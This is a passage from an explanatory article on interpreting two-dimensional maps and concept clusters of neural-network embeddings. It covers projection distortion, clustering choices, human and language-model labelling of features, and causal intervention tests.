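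The best-known dispute about such maps is in single-cell genomics, where researchers describe each cell by the activity of thousands of genes and often map the cells in two dimensions. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing so many dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. They found such extensive distortion and such inconsistent practices that they consider the maps counterproductive for exploring biological data. They recommend choosing features and projections to test a specific hypothesis.

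They also compared making the maps to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reject that comparison and argue that two-dimensional maps of single-cell data make sense.

Much of this disagreement may be about what a map is for. Chari and Pachter are right that such maps distort the data, but a distorted map can still be useful. A map of dog photographs, for example, can help someone find the ones taken on snow even if it greatly exaggerates the gap between snow and grass. The elephant comparison is still a warning to people who inspect clusters that a plot's recognisable overall shape can come entirely from the method.

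### How four research fields read their plots

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, business and physics that included such plots. They recorded what each paper used its plots for:

| Use of the plot | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing several clusters | 46 | 65% |
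| Giving meaning to regions or axes | 34 | 48% |
| Relating positions to another variable | 29 | 41% |
| Describing one cluster | 23 | 32% |
| Describing a single point | 9 | 13% |
| Comparing individual points | 8 | 11% |
| Describing outliers | 5 | 7% |

They describe misuse as common, but in their main findings they count only these uses, not errors. The misuses include treating the four quadrants of a plot as four clusters, adding titles and gridlines to UMAP axes as if the axes had meaning, and interpreting the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them. Some papers also reported statistical tests on projected coordinates. Many didn't report settings such as perplexity, so readers can't tell whether someone tried several settings and kept the most convincing plot.

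Some of the practices in the table are legitimate. PCA was by far the most common method in these papers, and interpreting its axes is legitimate because they have a meaning. Cashman and colleagues count using PCA to identify clusters as a misuse, because other methods do better in benchmark studies. But they suggest that designers of visual tools should use linear methods more often, because people can interpret distances and directions more easily in linear projections.

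The most worrying habit, found in many of the papers, is treating visible separation in a plot as proof that the measurements can distinguish known groups. One study of turmeric plants reported that PCA did not clearly separate three species but that a method trained on the species labels did. As with LDA, that separation needs checking on plants not used in the fitting.

Cashman and colleagues chose the 71 papers from those that had more than five citations and whose full text was easy to obtain, so the sample is not representative.

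### Clustering before or after projecting

An analyst who wants labelled groups on a map can cluster either the original vectors or their positions on the map. Ren, Hohman and Moritz (2025) argue for using the map positions in *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections*.

They give three reasons for computing clusters on the plane rather than in the embedding. First, these clusters match the groups that people see, whereas clusters computed in the embedding often overlap once they are on the plane. Second, the method is fast. It converts the plot into a density map of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, assigns each pixel to the peak uphill from it, merges minor peaks and cuts away the sparse edges. For 1.28 million images this took about 90 milliseconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for a fast program that clusters the points themselves. Third, the resulting regions have simple outlines, so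 a database can quickly find everything inside one and generate a label.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that these regions don't faithfully represent clusters in the original space. Their evaluation compared the regions only with those of another program that also worked on the plane, so it doesn't show how often the regions match clusters in the original space.

A projection can change which points group together. With the six dogs, cutting the longest link of the spanning tree gave different groups before and after PCA. *TopoMap* (2020) gives a larger example, using urban data from Times Square. Its method arranges samples so that groups merge at the same distances on the plane as in the original space. In contrast, t-SNE scattered one large connected group around the plot and broke apart even tightly connected groups. The clusters in a t-SNE plot may therefore be pieces of real clusters,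 and an analyst who clusters the plot could give one concept several names.

Clustering the original vectors isn't always better. In the robot-control embeddings, it produced thousands of tiny clusters. A compromise is to reduce the vectors to perhaps 50 dimensions for clustering, as Vielhaben and colleagues did, and to two only for the picture. Clustering on the plane is reasonable for labelling the regions of an interactive map, but it adds an avoidable source of error to claims about what the model groups together.

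When expected groups don't appear on a map, it helps to know whether they were lost in the neighbour graph or in the layout. Van der Hoorn and colleagues check the graph before computing a layout, using precision and recall. For a sample with a known label, precision is the share of its link weight that goes to samples with the same label. Recall measures how many of the samples with that label it links to.

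In the dog graph with k = 2 and equal weights, every image is linked to the other two with the same ground, so recall is 1. The A–D link lowers precision to 2/3 for A and D, and the average across all images is 0.89. The graph clearly contains the division into snow and grass, so if a map made from it failed to show the division, the layout would be the cause. The check requires labels, but if there are none, clusters computed in the embedding can be used instead.

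### Showing clusters from the full space

The simplest fix is to compute clusters in the embedding and colour or outline them on the map. The resulting overlaps are informative, although Ren and colleagues consider them confusing. If one cluster appears in two places, or two clusters share a region, the viewer can see where the layout and the clustering disagree.

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) links all activation vectors closer than some threshold, raises the threshold step by step, and records when groups merge, so it doesn't rely on a single clustering. A flow diagram shows the merges with class labels, and other views show the layout of the clusters and the distances between them. The groups are computed in the full activation space, so the projection can't create or destroy them.

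The method produces the same groups as single linkage, so it is equally sensitive to stray samples. Athreya and Rosen also deliberately leave out loops because they want to see how a network separates classes, so a ring of weekdays would look much like a line of weekdays.

Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, propose changing the layout itself. They cluster the data, project each cluster separately, and then move, rotate or mirror the finished pieces to fit them together. If δ is the original distance between two samples in different clusters and d their distance on the plane, the last step minimises

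Σ (αδ − d)²

over all such pairs. Setting α above 1 pushes the clusters apart.

The six dogs suit this approach well. Any three points fit on a plane without distortion, so the snow images and the grass images would each keep their exact distances. Only the distances between the two groups would be distorted.

A harder test used ten clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far from one another. With α = 1, Coda and colleagues obtained a ring of clusters with a radius of 4.40. Each cluster was about 7.32 across, so the ring had room for only about 2π × 4.40 / 7.32 ≈ 4 of them, and the ten overlapped. Doubling α removed almost all the overlap. But a plane can't hold more than three points at equal distances from one another, so the plot had to place some clusters closer together than others, even though they were no more similar.

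This approach is more transparent than t-SNE because the analyst explicitly chooses the clustering and the amount of extra separation. But the result depends completely on the clustering. If k-means has split a continuous cloud of points, a high α will produce convincing gaps between the pieces.

Network summaries show groups of samples instead of placing each sample separately. *ClusterGraph*, the method of Dłotko and colleagues, draws each cluster as a node and takes the distances between nodes from the original space. In one dataset with ten variables, UMAP placed a cluster far from the others, as if it were an outlier. In the network, it was closer to one of its neighbours than a cluster in the middle of the map was. Another cluster near the centre of the map was actually quite remote.

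In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues apply a similar network, called a ball mapper, to dictionary directions from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The algorithm covers the data with balls of a chosen radius, each centred on a sample. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a member. Two directions about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space and shared a node, although UMAP had distorted how close they were. A node containing directions for sugar, honey and bees connected foods with animals.

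Yan and colleagues present these as selected examples and don't measure how often the network is more accurate than UMAP. The node positions also come from UMAP or a layout algorithm, so only the links and each node's membership are reliable, and the links depend on the radius. For the six dogs, if D is the first centre and A the next, a radius of 3.4 gives one node with all three snow images and two linked nodes for the grass images. If D is again first and the radius is 3.7, D's ball also contains A, and the network connects all six dogs.

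## From a coherent picture to a claim about the model

Suppose that a plot of the 200 photographs of dogs in snow is accurate, with no false or missing neighbours. An analyst who concludes that the model relies on a concept of "dog in snow" still needs four premises:

1. The photographs are close together in the embedding.
2. They share a property that people can see.
3. The model represents that property.
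4. The model uses it to produce its output.

An accurate plot doesn't guarantee any of these. Closeness depends on the layer, the distance measure and the scaling. The visible property may be missing from members that nobody looked at, or the theme viewers found may depend on the collection, as in the BERT illusion. Even if every member has the property, the model may represent something else they share, such as the bright background in the photographs.

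A model can also represent something without using it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Hanna and colleagues in which a language model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 100 formed a U-shape that turned out to have no causal role. The weekday circles, in contrast, passed a causal test.

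### Dogs, snow or white backgrounds

Several labels fit every member of the snow-dog cluster, so the analyst needs photographs from outside it about which the labels make different predictions:

| Label | Dog on grass | Empty ski slope | Teapot on white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | inside | outside | outside |
| Snow | outside | inside | outside |
| Dog in snow | outside | outside | outside |
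| White background | outside | inside | inside |
| Outdoor photograph | inside | inside | outside |

A dog without snow and snow without a dog are enough to separate all the labels except "snow" and "white background", and the teapot separates those two.

Some results would need a follow-up. If the dog on grass and the ski slope both land inside the cluster, it may contain outdoor photographs, or anything with either a dog or snow. A photograph of an empty beach would help to distinguish these possibilities. If all three photographs land outside, "dog in snow" remains possible, but so do narrower labels such as "husky in snow", so the next photograph should show a poodle in snow.

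The analyst should keep the cluster fixed during this test, because running k-means again with the new photographs could move the centres, and a large batch of ski slopes might form its own cluster. Recording each photograph's distance from the snow-dog centre would also help, because k-means may assign an empty slope to a neighbouring cluster of skiers even if the slope is closer to the snow-dog centre than many of the dogs are. Fifty photographs of each kind would be much better than one, since any single photograph may be unusual in some other way.

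Many collections lack the necessary photographs, but suitable examples are often easier to produce for text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) treats a topic label as a prediction that the feature will respond to that topic however someone writes about it. It therefore tests features on rewordings, other languages, and both Cyrillic and Latin script, and counts any failure to respond as a miss.

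### How well people read example images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used the design described earlier, in which people study example photographs and then pick which of two new ones will strongly activate part of a network. In this study, which had ten participants, that part was a feature map, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.

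Participants were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate the feature map. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. Accuracy was only 73% when the example was a single strongly activating photograph, which is a reason not to represent a cluster by its medoid alone.

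*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a simple measure of how much an explanation helps:

utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

Without examples, participants in Borowski and colleagues' study performed close to chance, so the example photographs had a utility of about 0.4. This figure is close to a best case, because the new photographs also came from the extremes of the feature map's range.

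Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with 767 units from nine vision models and more than 1,900 crowdworkers. Accuracy was about 80%, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. For two of the models, they also made the task slightly harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, although the examples were the same. The activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate group at the top, so the less extreme photographs are unlikely to have activated the units for a completely different reason. People who can recognise the core of a cluster may therefore have little idea what the rest of it contains.

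An earlier experiment is closer to the question of dogs or snow, because it tested whether people could tell which part of a picture matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

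The study's 323 crowdworkers were right 60% of the time without examples and about 67% of the time with them, whether the examples were natural or synthetic. The examples therefore had a utility of only 0.07. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. The fixed-size squares may not always have covered the relevant feature neatly, which could have lowered accuracy.

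All three studies tested single units or feature maps, so the exact percentages may not apply to clusters. But the gap between 92% and 67% suggests that people are much better at recognising another typical member than at telling which of its features matter. Someone who correctly adds another picture of a dog in snow to the cluster may still not know whether covering the dog or the snow would make more difference.

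### Labels written by language models

Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models do it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual process, in which one model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it, and a scoring step tests how well the explanation predicts the feature's activations. The scores for individual features are then combined into an overall score.

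An early study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The study checked whether each neuron responded to all texts about the stated concept and to no others, and whether the neuron played a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described played little or no causal role.

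Labelling methods have improved since then, but a feature can have a high interpretability score and still fail to activate on many texts that fit its apparent theme. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

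Annotators judged 79% of the unsuccessful texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so poor imitations don't explain these failures. The 82 features are only 6% of the total, but the true share may be higher, because the researchers could test only about a fifth of the features they had sampled and suspect this selection favoured simpler ones.

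Machine-written labels can also influence people who see them next to the examples. In *DECODE* (2026), one expert couldn't identify a concept from a feature's examples and borrowed "careful examination of records" from the machine explanations, then found several examples that didn't fit. Another read the explanations first and reversed three judgements after looking more closely. Looking at a cluster's members before reading its label is an easy precaution.

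The experts also found two features whose explanations were each accurate, but they saw where the explanations failed only when they compared the features side by side. Similarly, "dog in snow" might be true of three neighbouring clusters without explaining what distinguishes them.

### Held-out members and matched random groups

One way to test a theme is to hold out some of the cluster's members and see whether the theme identifies them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) does this with clusters of features. GPT-4o reads explanations of several members, then tries to pick another member from a list that also contains four features from other clusters. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

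Success on such a test shows that the members have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't show which label is right. Someone using any of the five labels for the snow-dog cluster could pick out another dog in snow from among four kitchen utensils. The test is more informative if the outsiders are dogs on grass and empty ski slopes.

Comparison with random groups shows how much structure would appear without any concept. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use both checks in a method called Bag-of-Dims. It ignores the size of each number in an embedding and keeps only its sign. To find clusters without labels, the method takes these steps:

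1. Run every token (a word or piece of a word) through the model on its own, and record whether each coordinate is above or below its average for the whole vocabulary.
2. Take one token as a seed and find the 60 others whose signs agree with it most often.
3. Find the coordinates on which these neighbours disagree, and cluster the neighbours by their signs on those coordinates alone. The neighbours of "France" split into groups such as names for Paris and other countries.
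4. Discard groups with fewer than eight members. Keep a remaining group only if its members' signs are more predictable than random content of the same size and shape, by at least one bit per member.
5. Repeat this for every seed and merge groups that have nearly the same members.

As a final check, the researchers split each cluster in half, work out the typical signs from one half, and test whether those signs distinguish the other half from random tokens. In eight catalogues from four language models, each with 37,000 to 682,000 clusters, the average AUC was at least 0.985, so a held-out member almost always outscored a random token.

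That figure is less impressive than it looks because the split happens after the clustering, so the held-out members were already used to form the cluster. They are similar to the other members by construction, which makes them easy to tell apart from random tokens. Setting tokens aside before step 2 would be a stricter test.

The comparison with random content has a similar weakness, since near neighbours should have more predictable signs even in a continuous cloud. An untrained model is a better control because the researchers can repeat the whole search on it. With 200 seeds in each of three untrained models, they found one cluster in total, and its members had no common meaning. The clusters in the trained models therefore come from training, though this doesn't prove that each one is a separate concept.

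Nalagatla and colleagues also tested 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, choosing up to 50 example tokens for each by hand. They looked for the single coordinate whose sign best separated the examples from the rest of the vocabulary. A useless coordinate would score 0.5, but the best of several thousand will score higher by chance. In 100 random sets of 50 tokens, the best coordinate usually scored below about 0.65, so a score near that level could be due to chance. For the real concepts, the best coordinate averaged between 0.85 and 0.88.

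### Other data and repeated runs

A theme may not carry over to other data, as the BERT sentences showed. When Nalagatla and colleagues applied concepts found from isolated tokens to running text, the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model. Most of the structure carried over, but about 42% of the coordinates changed sign.

Words with two meanings provided a sharper test. In one model, "date" matched 88% of the expected signs for "fruit" when it meant the fruit, and 58% when it didn't. Across four models, the intended meaning scored higher in 69% to 83% of cases. These comparisons keep the spelling the same and change the meaning, much as testing the snow-dog cluster with a dog on grass keeps the dog and changes the background. They also expose errors, such as "copper" matching the signs for "metal" better in the sentence where it did not mean the metal.

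Repeating a whole analysis shows how much the result varies by chance. In a related experiment, Nalagatla and colleagues tried to make models write fluently about a chosen concept. Success rates in repeated runs varied by about 2 percentage points for two of the models and 10 for the other two. Those other two succeeded in 60% and 71% of trials, so the gap between them could be mostly noise. For a concept cluster, the equivalent is to rerun the clustering algorithm with different starting centres or a different sample of photographs. If the same members keep ending up together, the grouping is stable, but its name could still be wrong.

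### Changing the representation

To test whether the models use the concepts, Nalagatla and colleagues reversed the coordinate signs that characterised each concept and measured the change in the model's scores for related words. The scores fell by 5 to 24 points in 18 of 20 combinations of model and concept. Reversing the same number of random coordinates usually had a much smaller effect, but for countries in Mistral 7B it lowered the scores by 3.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the concept's own coordinates.

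The effect also depended on the layer. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, reversing the signs had an effect at layer 60 but not at layer 48, although the concepts were about equally easy to detect at both. Nalagatla and colleagues think later layers rebuild the pattern from the rest of the text. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses the concept.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why observation can't replace this kind of test. Ordinary inputs show how the output changes only along the directions in which the activations naturally vary, so two models could behave identically on all those inputs and still react differently to an edit in another direction. The paper proves that observational data therefore can't, in general, determine the size or even the sign of an edit's effect.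 A display of a concept cluster has the same limitation, because it contains only observed samples.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task barely changed this probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They selected this example after the main analysis, but the broader results show the same pattern. In four models, predictions based on a linear probe got the direction of the change right in only 17% to 35% of cases, while predictions based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, got it right in 91% to 97%.

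Intervening on an embedding tests whether the model uses a representation, but doesn't establish what the representation means. If moving an embedding away from the snow-dog cluster lowers the score for "dog sled", the model uses some property represented there, but that property could be either dogs or snow. The analyst should measure outputs that would differ depending on which label is right. For example, moving the embeddings of photographs of dogs on grass towards the cluster should raise the score for "snowplough" if the property is snow.

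### Using pictures to find hypotheses

A plot used only to suggest a hypothesis doesn't have to pass these checks. It can be distorted, selective or even misleading and still be useful, as long as the later test of the hypothesis doesn't depend on it.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses cluster labels only to help users find their way around the data. A language model writes each label from the 30 prompts nearest the cluster's centroid and 20 chosen at random. The labels play no part in forming the clusters or in the statistical tests, so a bad label may waste a user's time but can't affect a test result.

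The test needs fresh data for the same reason that a search through many planes does. Suppose an analyst considers 20 independent, false ideas about a cluster, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the analyst picks the best idea and tests it once on new data, the chance of a false success falls to 5%. Guo and colleagues also use separate data, choosing features with 7,063 prompts and measuring their effects with another 1,755.

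Fresh data must also be independent of the data that suggested the idea. Wulff and colleagues' robot embeddings include samples taken only ten frames apart in the same recording. A random split would put near-copies on both sides, so an analyst should assign each recording entirely to one side. New photographs from the same source can show that a pattern wasn't an accident of sampling, but they share any gaps in that source.

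A practical objection to exploratory use is that the follow-up test often never happens, and readers remember a striking plot as if it were the result. Researchers may also never form a hypothesis about a subgroup that the display hides because it doesn't appear among the examples. Writing down a prediction before collecting new data helps with the first problem. For the snow-dog cluster, the prediction could be as simple as "most empty ski slopes will fall inside the cluster, and most dogs on grass will not".
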